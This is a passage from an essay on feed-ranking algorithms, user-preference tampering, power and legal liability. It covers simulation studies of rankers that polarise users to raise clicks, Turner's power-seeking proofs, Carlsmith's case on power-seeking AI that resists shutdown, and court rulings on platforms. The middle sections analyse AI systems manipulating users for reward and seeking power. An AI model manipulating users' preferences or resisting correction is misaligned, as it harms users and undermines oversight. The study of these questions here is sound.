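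Critics accept that a sophisticated enough system would learn to change what people want, but doubt that existing feeds do. Changing someone's tastes is slow and uncertain, whereas showing her a post she already wants to click on gets a click immediately. A ranker that learned only from the next click would show partisan videos to a partisan viewer, and watching them might make her more partisan. The result would look like the one Russell describes, even though the ranker had learned nothing about how to change people. A ranker might also show her a channel she had never heard of, which makes later clicks more likely without changing her tastes.

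Clicks are a dated example, since *Agentic AI* (2026) puts YouTube's switch from click-through to watch time and session length at around 2011–2012. Russell's argument would also apply to watch time if some people are easier to keep watching than others. But the harm he describes is uncertain. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (2023), Stray, Thorburn and Bengani call the evidence for these three popular ideas mixed. Stray works at the Berkeley research centre that Russell founded.

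### A test for user tampering

Settling the dispute requires distinguishing a ranker that exploits its effect on people from one that merely has an effect. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) offers a definition that does this. It starts from the fact that a system records clicks but not the interests behind them. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The system's recommendations may also change these hidden interests, and so change later clicks.

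Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable if a system could raise its expected reward by changing users' interests. They say a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something that the same training wouldn't have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations couldn't change users' preferences.

Suppose a left-leaning user has a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Right-wing posts annoy her, and each one raises her chance of clicking on later left-wing posts by 0.05, up to a limit of 0.75. The system has 30 posts to recommend. (The 0.05 is invented; the other figures come from Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.)

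| Plan | Expected clicks if her preferences can't change | Expected clicks if they can |
|---|---|---|
| 30 left-wing posts | 12 | 12 |
| 7 right-wing posts, then 23 left-wing posts | 9.9 | 17.95 |

A system trained where preferences can't change would learn the first plan, and a system that plans ahead where they can change would learn the second. The seven right-wing posts are the sign of tampering, because a ranker optimizing only for the next click would start with a left-wing post. The definition compares two sets of recommendations, so it doesn't require the system to know that it is annoying anyone, or to represent anything at all.

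Kasirzadeh and Evans then trained a simple reinforcement learning system on five simulated users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the 30 posts finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it mostly showed them left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It left the centrist's preferences alone, since no post it could show would have changed them. The same three phases appeared with simulated users not used in training.

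The researchers had built the polarizing effect into the simulated users, based on evidence that seeing a lot of content from the other side can harden people's views. So the simulation shows that a learner can find and use such an effect if it exists, but not that the effect is large enough to find among the other reasons real people click.

A much cruder system did about as well. It picked posts at random for the first third of the session, then showed only posts from the source that had earned the most clicks per post. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the tampering strategy even though an alternative earned similar rewards. But the result also suggests that tampering added little reward in this case. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the random posts include some from the other side, which polarizes users a little by accident.

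### How far does a feed move people?

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way for a company to use its existing records to estimate, before releasing a new ranker, how that ranker would change people's preferences. They train a model on what earlier rankers showed people and what those people chose, so that it learns how preferences tend to develop. The model can then simulate how the same people's preferences would develop under the new ranker.

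It is harder to say which changes are bad, since people change their minds all the time. Carroll and colleagues avoid the question by choosing a few developments they consider safe, and treating large departures from them as suspicious. One safe development is that people keep their original preferences. The other, which they call natural, is that people change as they would if the feed showed them random posts. They measure the distance like this:

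distance = Σ (value of the chosen post to the user as the feed has changed her − its value to her under the safe preferences)

They tested the idea on simulated users with several rankers. One looked only at the next choice, and another planned ahead. A third planned ahead but also scored posts by the two sets of safe preferences, which penalized it for moving users away from those preferences.

| Ranker | Value by users' new preferences | Value by their original preferences | Value by their natural preferences |
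|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ranker that planned ahead got the most engagement, but the posts it got people to choose were worth roughly nothing by their original preferences. This is what Russell fears. The ranker that looked only at the next choice moved people in the same direction, though less far, which gives the critics some support. A shift in people's tastes is therefore not evidence that a ranker has learned to shift them.

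Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward manipulation by making users with certain preferences more predictable. They say that not every real setting will be like this. They also describe the engagement lost to the penalty as slight, but in their table it is about 30%, and the penalized ranker does worse than the one that never planned ahead. Few companies would voluntarily accept such a loss.

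Which preferences count as safe is also disputable. If a good feed turns a user into a keen chess player, her preferences have moved away from her original ones, and probably from those she would have developed by seeing random posts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests allowing some change but limiting both the total change and the size of each step, relative to a baseline. Somebody would still have to choose the baseline, and the paper acknowledges that the right one depends on context.

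### What platforms now train for

Russell's argument applies best to systems that plan ahead, and X's published ranker predicts only immediate reactions. But some large platforms now train their rankers for long-term engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this. Pinterest wants people to come back, but a return visit may happen days later, and it is hard to tell which of hundreds of recommendations caused it. So the engineers looked for behaviour within a single visit that predicts later visits.

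Engineers studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it at least three days a week for the next two weeks. Saving posts and following a trail of related ones, which the engineers call a "rabbit hole", tended to come before the change. Flicking through many topics did not, after the engineers accounted for how much each person had seen. They turned the promising behaviours into rewards, and Pinterest now uses these rewards to train rankers for its home feed, related posts, search and notifications.

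Wang and colleagues acknowledge that deeper use is only correlated with faster return, and people who already love the app probably save more posts. But the new rewards did raise engagement and retention in controlled tests. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports an earlier two-month Pinterest test with about 12 million users in each group. Training for revisits increased clicks on revisited posts by about 1% to 1.4%.

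Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has used reinforcement learning to estimate the lifetime value of a viewer's relationship with a creator. According to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), a test on a fifth of Kuaishou's short-video users raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper's claim that the retention gain equals millions of extra active users can't be right. On a platform with 100 million users, 0.021% is about 21,000 people, and it would take nearly 5 billion users for it to reach even one million.

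Planning ahead can make a much bigger difference within one visit. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on a video platform with 40 million users, which compared a ranker that planned for the whole visit with one that considered only the next step. The planner increased the number of videos people watched by 8.85%, and the number they watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. So training on short-term reactions doesn't always produce the same feed as planning ahead.

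But these results don't show user tampering. The published figures measure watching, saving and returning, which can all go up while people's tastes stay the same. People may have watched more because the ranker put the videos in a better order, as in the chess example. Nobody can train a ranker on real people whose preferences never change, so a company can't apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition directly. But it could show both groups the same selection of videos after the test and see whether the two groups choose differently.

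There is better evidence that a ranker can make an influence last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for the public good. The campaign changed how people behaved, and the ranker learned from that behaviour and kept adjusting their feeds after the campaign ended. It didn't need to represent the campaign to prolong its effects. The platform became more engaging, which the campaign was not intended to achieve.

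Other effects may last only as long as people keep using the feed. In the mathematical model in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user who keeps clicking as before ends up with a mixture of her original opinion and the one the feed recommends. If her original opinion is 0 and has a weight of 0.6, and the feed recommends 1, her opinion settles at 0.4. If she gradually stops using the feed, it drifts back to 0. Real people's opinions may not drift back, especially if they followed new accounts while using the feed, as people in the X experiment did.

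### Who keeps the gains?

Suppose X deletes its ranker tonight, runs a newest-first feed for a week, and then trains a new ranker from scratch. The table tracks what the old ranker helped build up.

| What has built up | Where it is | What happens to it when the ranker goes | Who can use it next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of behaviour | The company's servers | It stays | The company, to train another ranker |
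| Learned patterns | The ranker's internal numbers | It disappears, but new training can recover much of it | The company |
| Knowledge of what brings people back | Rewards and test results | It stays | The company |
| The habit of opening the app | Users | It mostly stays, at least for a while | The company, and creators |
| An audience | Lists of followers | It stays | Creators, as long as the company shows their posts |
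| Revenue | The company's bank account | It stays | The company and its owners |
| Changed opinions | Users | It may stay | Parties and causes that the change happens to favour |

The ranker contains only the learned patterns, and the company owns the file that holds them. A deleted ranker takes nothing with it, unlike a sacked newspaper editor, who can use her reputation and contacts at a rival paper. Pinterest can easily carry gains from one ranker to the next because Wang and colleagues designed its rewards to work with any kind of model. It can train a replacement using whatever it has learned about what brings people back.

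One could object that the optimizer includes the training process, which continues after a particular ranker is gone, so it keeps the records and habits each time it produces a new ranker. This is a fair description as long as the objective stays the same. But if X decided to train for calm conversation, the records and habits built up over years of training for replies would serve the new objective instead of the old one. At TikTok, ByteDance and the American venture share the gains.

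Some of the gains go to politicians and parties rather than the company. A politician whose followers found her through the feed can speak to them elsewhere, and a party keeps the votes of people the feed happened to move toward it. In Barry's terms, the party may just have been lucky, but it can now use its seats in parliament to get other things it wants.

### Power as the ability to pursue many goals

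The difference between the ranker and the company fits a mathematical definition of power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it as the average ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current situation. A goal assigns a reward R to every situation, and V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards by pursuing that goal perfectly, with later rewards discounted by γ at each step. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

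Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end has to take whatever reward is there, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two places to stay will pick the better one for its goal, which gives 2/3 on average. With nine places, the average is 9/10. More options give an agent more power because one of them is more likely to suit its goal, whatever that goal is.

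One can apply Turner and colleagues' definition of power to feeds, though they don't discuss them. Imagine that a company can run nine kinds of feed, and that each serves any given goal to a random degree between 0 and 1. The company can pick the best feed for each goal, so it averages 9/10. A ranker that optimizes for replies produces the same kind of feed whatever the goal is, so it averages 1/2. Real feeds overlap too much for these exact numbers to apply, but the company still seems to have more power than the ranker. More users and better data let the company do many things it couldn't do before, such as sell a new kind of ad, promote a cause or start a shop, while they only make the ranker better at attracting replies.

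Even if the ranker exists only to get replies, that goal alone is a poor measure of its power. Turner and colleagues accept that their measure of power depends on which goals one averages over. If the only goal is to be in the dead end, then the dead end has the maximum possible power. By that standard, a prisoner who wants only to stay in his cell is as powerful as anyone could be, though it makes more sense to call him satisfied.

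A single goal can still give an agent a reason to seek power. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments, including many where someone can shut the agent down, keeping a range of options open is the best strategy for most goals. When a user deletes the app, a ranker trained on retention loses all future reward from her. If the ranker learns to keep her, it may be seeking power in this formal sense. But it can only order posts. It can't spend the revenue from her visits or refuse an update. The proofs also concern agents that pursue their goals perfectly, which no trained ranker does.

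### Why Carlsmith requires strategic awareness

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith also starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he argues that people will have strong incentives to build highly capable AI systems that make plans, and will find it hard to give them the right objectives. Some of these systems may then seek power over people, and might eventually disempower humanity.

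The argument applies only to systems with what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. A system has it if the models it plans with represent, reasonably accurately, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the world. It should be able to answer, about as well as a person can, questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use those answers in its plans. AlphaGo makes plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go. Nothing in X's published ranker could answer either question, though a language model now can easily.

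Carlsmith needs this requirement because his argument is about systems that seek power as a means. To choose a plan because it leads to more power, a system must be able to tell which plans do. He also thinks such a system is so dangerous because it seeks power. Nuclear contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist cleanup. If a system doesn't seek power, as X's ranker doesn't, it can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people try to correct it.

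Bales points out that the argument for power-seeking AI is about power to do things, and doesn't by itself establish power over anyone. Gaining power to do something need not take power from others. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer can become rich while her patients become healthier. Similarly, a ranker that gets better at finding chess lessons may leave its users better able to do what they want.

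According to Bales, whether a system has a use for extra resources depends largely on how broad its goals are. A program asked whether to buy a certain share in the next minute has little use for them, whereas a program told to make as much money as possible forever could always use more. X's ranker is like the first program because each of its predictions concerns one person and one post. A ranker trained on retention has a longer-term goal, but one that still covers only what people do on one app.

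But Bales adds in a footnote that many systems with narrow goals could together have the effect of one system with a broad goal, even if none of them has that goal. He compares them to locusts, each of which eats very little while the swarm strips a region. He leaves this possibility for other work. It describes feeds rather well, though, because the same model makes billions of small ranking decisions a day and their effects may not cancel out.

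### Selection without awareness

Selection is the best reply to Carlsmith's requirement. A flu virus has no model of the world, but it has spread to every continent because the variants that spread best left the most copies. Carlsmith says in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than nuclear waste is, but sets them aside because they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. That is reasonable if the worry is being outwitted, but influence can grow and last without outwitting anyone.

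Companies regularly choose between rankers. Suppose two rankers both optimize only for the next click and do equally well on the first day, but one happens to favour ongoing feuds between creators. Two months later, its users have come to care who wins, and they open the app more often. The company sees the higher retention and uses this ranker for everyone. It has selected the ranker that changed people, though neither ranker planned anything. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss simulations of a related process by David Krueger and colleagues, in which training repeatedly favoured the more successful members of a population of models.

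This rescues part of Russell's claim. The critics may be right that a ranker which learns from the next click can't learn to change people, but a two-month test with millions of users can reward changes that the ranker itself could never have detected. If the test counts as part of the learning process, the outcome is user tampering by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, because the feuds would have given that ranker no advantage if feeds couldn't change people's preferences. The gains can also compound. If a company makes one such choice a month and each adds 0.5% to the time people spend, the total after two years is about 13%. (These numbers are invented too.)

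Selection by a company is more like farming than an epidemic. Wheat covers a vast area of farmland because people kept sowing seed from the plants that suited them. Its influence has grown and lasted, and a country that lives on bread can't easily stop growing it. But the farmers sell the grain and can switch to a different variety next year. A platform may likewise find it very expensive to give up engagement ranking, even though the ranker does nothing to prevent it.

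A computer virus comes closer than a feed-ranking algorithm to accumulating power of its own. Without being aware of anything, it uses each machine it infects to reach others, and it keeps spreading when people want it to stop. Rankers spread only when a company's staff decide to copy them, and they get more computing power only when the company pays for it. If a company let software select, copy and fund its rankers with nobody reviewing the results, the rankers would be much more like the virus.

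## Who do courts and regulators hold answerable for a recommendation?

People can be legally responsible for things they had little power over, and can escape responsibility for things they did. If an employee drives a delivery van into someone's garden wall, her employer usually has to pay for the repair, even if he was nowhere near the van. A foreign diplomat who hits the same wall may owe nothing, because diplomats are immune from most lawsuits. Since nobody can sue a ranking algorithm, courts and regulators have to decide which people or companies answer for a feed, even if philosophers never agree about whose power it is.

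### Learning machines and many hands

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine changes its own rules as it learns, they may no longer be able to do either, and Matthias thought it would then be unfair to blame them. Since it makes no sense to blame the machine, nobody is left to hold responsible.

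Rankers partly fit this description. If one fills a teenager's feed with dieting videos, no engineer chose them, and perhaps none could have predicted them. But people can be responsible for a risk without knowing exactly what will happen. A man who fires a gun into the air doesn't know where the bullet will land, but we still blame him for firing it. Facebook's staff could not have said which false post would spread next, but from 2019 they knew that rewarding angry reactions generally helped such posts spread.

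The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, the problem of many hands, which arises even without a learning machine. When many people contribute to a result, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. At a platform, one engineer may propose a ranking weight, another may test it, and a manager may approve it. Creators then write posts to suit it, and users reply to those posts. Most of these people can truthfully say that the result would have been much the same without them.

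The law avoids much of this problem by treating a company as a single legal person. A court can order Meta to pay without finding out which employee raised the weight on replies. This practical arrangement doesn't show that Meta is a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, since even a shell company with no staff is a legal person.

### Is the feed the company's own speech?

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Texas law barred them from removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. Trade associations whose members include Facebook and YouTube sued, arguing that the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference, also protects a company's choices about its feed.

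In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion largely accepted this argument for Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. She compared these feeds to a newspaper's opinion page and to a parade whose organisers decide who may march. Other people write the posts, but "the larger offering is the platform's". Her main evidence was the companies' published guidelines about what they don't want in their feeds. Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech in one quarter of 2021. The Court didn't decide whether to strike down either law, because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered.

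Kagan treats the algorithm as the company's way of carrying out its guidelines, much as Morriss would call it a vehicle. But guidelines explain little of the order in which most posts appear. In the toy case, the angry post ranked above the news report because of the weight on replies, and neither post broke a rule. Kagan said in a footnote that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to content standards.

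Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately about such feeds. She thought that if people decide to remove posts that support a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice, which the First Amendment protects. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts she will like. She also asked about a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool determine what counts as hateful. In such cases, what happens to a post may have little connection to any person's decision about which ideas deserve to be heard.

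Barrett's doubt about speech resembles Matthias's doubt about blame. Both suspect that a learning system can separate people from a result so much that it is no longer really theirs. Justice Samuel Alito, in an opinion that two other justices joined, added that platforms may not even know which factors their algorithms use.

Barrett also pointed out that foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights, so foreign control of a platform could matter. For TikTok's American feed, a court might have to decide whether the joint venture or ByteDance makes the choices. To do that, it would need to know who sets the ranking weights, which is still not public.

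### The San Jose ruling

In August 2026 Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, considered feeds much closer to the kind Kagan had set aside. A California law, SB 976, bars platforms from giving minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent. Google, Meta and TikTok each challenged it and asked Davila to block this part of the law while their cases proceeded. In its complaint, Meta (2025) argued that its "expressive choices" affect every feed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

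Davila refused. According to the passage quoted in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), he found that the companies relied on algorithms to predict what would interest each user, and that their decision to use this "number-crunching" was not an expressive judgment. The Next Web's *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* describes his view of the feed as closer to a mirror than a message. The ruling is provisional because Davila decided only that the companies were unlikely to win, and they have appealed. He also refused to suspend this part of the law during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

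Techdirt objects that, under the ruling, the law protects a company's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one. These decisions are hard to separate in a ranked feed. X shows 35 posts at a time, so adding one post pushes another out. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, adds that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful posts they seem to enjoy.

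The mirror comparison is also misleading if it suggests that the user alone determines what she sees. The company chooses the weights, and in the toy case those weights determined which post she saw.

Davila could still be right that the choice of a weight expresses nothing. An authority that controls a city's traffic lights has power over drivers without expressing an opinion to them. Whether a feed is speech is a separate question from whether it gives somebody power. If the companies lose their appeal, they will have to change what they show to minors, but the ruling won't mean that they lacked control over it.

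### Section 230 and the Blackout Challenge

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, limits lawsuits over harm. Under it, courts can't treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user libels you on Facebook, you can sue the user but not Facebook.

Congress passed Section 230 after a New York court held in 1995 that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it had screened other posts. That ruling made it safer for a service to screen nothing. Section 230 removed the liability for screening, but Congress wrote it before feeds picked different posts for each user.

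In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether Section 230 covers recommendations. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok had recommended on her For You page. Her mother sued, and a lower court dismissed the case under that law.

The appeals court revived most of the lawsuit. It reasoned that Section 230 protects a company only from claims about other people's speech. The Supreme Court had just said in *Moody* that a platform's curated feed is its own expression, so the appeals court concluded that a recommendation on the For You page was TikTok's own speech and not protected by Section 230.

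The judges attached some limits to their decision. TikTok had recommended the video without Nylah asking for it. They said that if she had searched for it, TikTok might have been more like a store of other people's videos. TikTok had also accepted that the algorithm described in the complaint was like those in *Moody* and didn't respond only to users' behaviour. The judges allowed the mother's case to continue, but did not find that TikTok was to blame.

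Judge Paul Matey agreed with part of the result for a different reason. The complaint alleged that TikTok knew that the challenge was spreading, that its algorithm was sending the videos to children, and that several children had died. Matey thought Section 230 protected TikTok for hosting the videos but not for knowingly recommending them. This approach doesn't require a court to decide whether a ranking is speech. McBrien's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (2024) also accepts the outcome on Section 230 but doubts the majority's reasoning.

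### Can a company have it both ways?

Meta calls its feeds its own expression when a state tries to regulate them. But when people sue over what a feed showed someone, Meta and other companies invoke a law about information provided by somebody else. Justice Clarence Thomas, whom the Third Circuit quoted, complained that platforms are "fully responsible for their websites" when this brings them constitutional protection, but disclaim responsibility when it could make them liable.

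New York judges accepted both arguments in a case about a mass shooting. In May 2022 a gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo. Survivors and victims' relatives sued Meta, YouTube, Reddit and other companies, alleging that their platforms had addicted him and their recommendation algorithms had fed him racist posts. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the New York Appellate Division ruled for the companies. In what the judges called "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", Section 230 protected the companies if the posts were other people's speech, and the First Amendment protected them if the feed was their own speech.

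They also thought the reasoning in *Anderson* would defeat the purpose of Section 230. If recommending a post makes it the platform's own speech, a platform becomes liable for every libel its ranker recommends, and nearly every large platform ranks posts. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) also argues that Section 230 should protect recommendations.

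The companies' position is more consistent than Thomas suggests. The editor of a poetry anthology can claim the selection as her own without claiming to have written the poems. A print publisher may still have to pay damages if one of the poems libels somebody, but Congress shielded online services from that liability so that they could select and remove posts without risking it.

The defence that somebody else provided the content works against complaints about the posts, but not against complaints about how the company selects them. One way to tell the two kinds of complaint apart is to imagine the same design with different posts. If TikTok had recommended cooking videos to Nylah, the harm in her case would not have happened, so it depended on both the video and the choice to show it to her. But an app with autoplay might keep a child awake until three in the morning with almost any videos,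 and the company can hardly say that somebody else provided that feature.

The First Amendment half of the argument is also weaker than it sounds, since newspapers have First Amendment protection and still lose libel cases. That half succeeded in the Buffalo case partly because the families had conceded that the racist posts were lawful speech.

The New York judges and Davila disagreed about whether choosing posts for engagement is expression. The families alleged that the companies had chosen posts to maximise the gunman's engagement. The New York Appellate Division reasoned that the feeds therefore did not respond "solely" to his behaviour, and so counted as expression. Davila thought that predicting what users will find engaging was not expression. Companies that want protection for their speech therefore have a reason to stress how much they decide, which may later help someone show that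 they could have decided differently.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Plaintiffs in Los Angeles avoided much of this argument by suing over how companies had built their apps. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports on the trial in a suit by a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who said she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers argued that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters led her to use the apps compulsively, and that this caused her depression and anxiety.

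In March 2026 the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the total to Meta and the rest to Google, which owns YouTube. The jurors had to find that her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems and that defective design had caused the harm, but not that the apps were the only cause. The companies had pointed to abuse at home and argued that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. Both disagreed with the verdict, and Google said it would appeal. About 2,000 similar cases were pending.

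Assigning percentages is a practical answer to the problem of many hands, because a court can divide damages without finding a single culprit. But Meta's 70% compares it only with Google, so it doesn't measure Meta's share of the power. TikTok and Snapchat had settled before the trial, and the percentages might have been quite different if they had stayed in the case. The verdict also provides only indirect evidence about ranking, since a feed can be endless regardless of how its posts are ordered.

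The documents shown to the jury are better evidence about power than the percentages are. According to one internal memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. According to another document, the company had to "bring them in as tweens" to succeed with teenagers. The documents suggest that Meta tracked children's return visits and wanted young users to form a habit, which is relevant to whether it favoured the outcome in Abizadeh's sense, regardless of the verdict.

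More such documents will probably come out. In another case against Meta, the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that a company can't immediately appeal when a judge denies it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that small services will also have to fight long and expensive cases, and may remove users' posts to avoid them.

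### The Buffalo decision

New York's highest court ruled for the companies in the Buffalo case on 23 November 2026. Peltz (2026) gives the vote as 4–3 in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*. Goldman (2026) counts it as 3–1–3 in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, because one of the four judges in the majority wrote separately and agreed with much of the dissent.

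The majority upheld the dismissal of the claims against Discord, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan under Section 230, because the families had not specified what was addictive about those services. It dismissed the claims against Meta, YouTube and Reddit on causation rather than Section 230. Even if everything the families alleged was true, the majority held, the shooting was not "a natural and foreseeable consequence" of how those companies had designed their platforms, because the gunman's own actions were so extraordinary that they broke the chain of causation.

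Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast the fourth vote, thought the families had adequately alleged that the companies designed addictive products. But these products had allegedly harmed the gunman, who then did extensive research and planning before he attacked other people. She knew of no case in which a court had held that provocative content legally caused a violent crime. She also worried that companies could be liable for an enormous range of acts if a correlation between using social media and doing harm were enough.

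Judge Jenny Rivera wrote for the three dissenters, who would have let the case continue. They cited the gunman's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict". So four of the seven judges thought the families had a plausible claim about addictive design, and a different but overlapping four thought the companies should not have to answer for the shooting.

The majority limited its conclusion to the unusual facts of the case, and Goldman thinks it did not intend its short, unsigned opinion to set an influential precedent. Someone who, like Kaley, says an app harmed her directly could still sue in New York.

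The majority accepted the families' allegations for the sake of argument and still decided that the social media companies should not have to answer for the shooting. The court did not rule out that the feeds had influenced the gunman, who told another court that he had believed what he read online. It also did not rule on the families' claims against other defendants, who include his parents. The gunman is serving a life sentence, so the shooting did not leave a responsibility gap.

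Lazar's test for whether software exercises power itself also uses foreseeability. If nobody at a company could foresee an effect, the company may escape liability under the court's rule, while under Lazar's test the power starts to belong to the ranker, which can't pay damages. A company could then benefit from not studying what its feed does. Matey's approach has a similar weakness, since a company can avoid knowing about a harm by not looking for it. A court can reduce this incentive by asking what a careful company would have foreseen, as courts usually do in negligence cases.

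### From liability to power

A verdict against a company can be evidence of its power. In a negligent design case, the plaintiff usually has to point to something the company could reasonably have done differently, and nearly every account of power requires that whoever holds it could have acted differently. But the plaintiff doesn't have to show that the company intended the harm, so a company can lose in court without having exercised power over it by Weber's or Russell's definition.

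A company's win in court is often weaker evidence about who controls a feed than a loss is, because the win may rest on legal immunity. If Congress repealed Section 230, platforms would become much easier to sue, but they would have no more control over their feeds than they have today.

Courts also choose only among the parties in front of them. No plaintiff will sue the millions of people whose clicks trained a ranker, but a plaintiff has good reason to sue a company that can afford to pay. The court then decides whether a particular defendant owes a particular plaintiff something, a much narrower question than whose power shaped the feed.

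### Who gains control from new rules?

Regulators can act before anyone sues, and their rules may change who has power over a feed as well as who is blamed for it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. Every year they must assess the risks their systems create, such as harm to children or public debate, and take steps to reduce them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

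The duty to assess risks may do the most to close a responsibility gap. A company that has studied a danger and written a report about it can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen it. The duty also gives regulators some of the knowledge that platforms otherwise keep to themselves. But the company still controls the ranking. When the EU told TikTok in November 2026 to change its feed, TikTok's engineers still had to work out what to change.

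Australia's government plans to go further by changing the default. Australians would see posts in chronological order unless they chose the algorithm, whereas Europeans who want an unprofiled feed have to switch to it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that Meta and other companies usually reply that people claim to prefer such feeds but then use the apps less. He suggests that less scrolling might be good for people, even if it is bad for the companies.

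A chronological default takes control of the order away from the company but gives the user only part of it. Suppose a woman follows ten friends who each post once a day and a news site that posts 30 times. The news site supplies 30 of the 40 posts, or 75% of her feed, and it can increase its share by posting more. She has real control because she can unfollow the site, but until she does, accounts that post more have more influence over what she sees. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, the chronological feed also contained more posts from untrustworthy sources.

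The table compares these measures with the California law and with a tool that Instagram introduced itself.

| Measure | Who gains control | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules | Regulators, and users who switch feeds | The design of the ranking, subject to the regulators' demands |
| California's SB 976 | Parents, who can refuse a personalised feed | The ranking for adults, and for minors whose parents consent |
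| Australia's plan | Users, and accounts that post often | The ranking for everyone who opts in |
| Instagram's "Your Algorithm" | Users, over topics | The objective, the weights and the tool itself |

Instagram began testing "Your Algorithm" on its short videos in October 2025 and brought it to the main feed in June 2026. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, Instagram's system lists topics based on a user's activity in the app. The user can then edit the list to show what they do and don't like, and the system adjusts their feed.

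This is easier than skipping hundreds of cooking videos to get the same result on TikTok. It also tells Instagram what she wants, which it would otherwise have to infer from her behaviour. But the list covers only topics, so she can ask for more chess and less football without being able to change how much a reply counts when Instagram ranks the chess posts.
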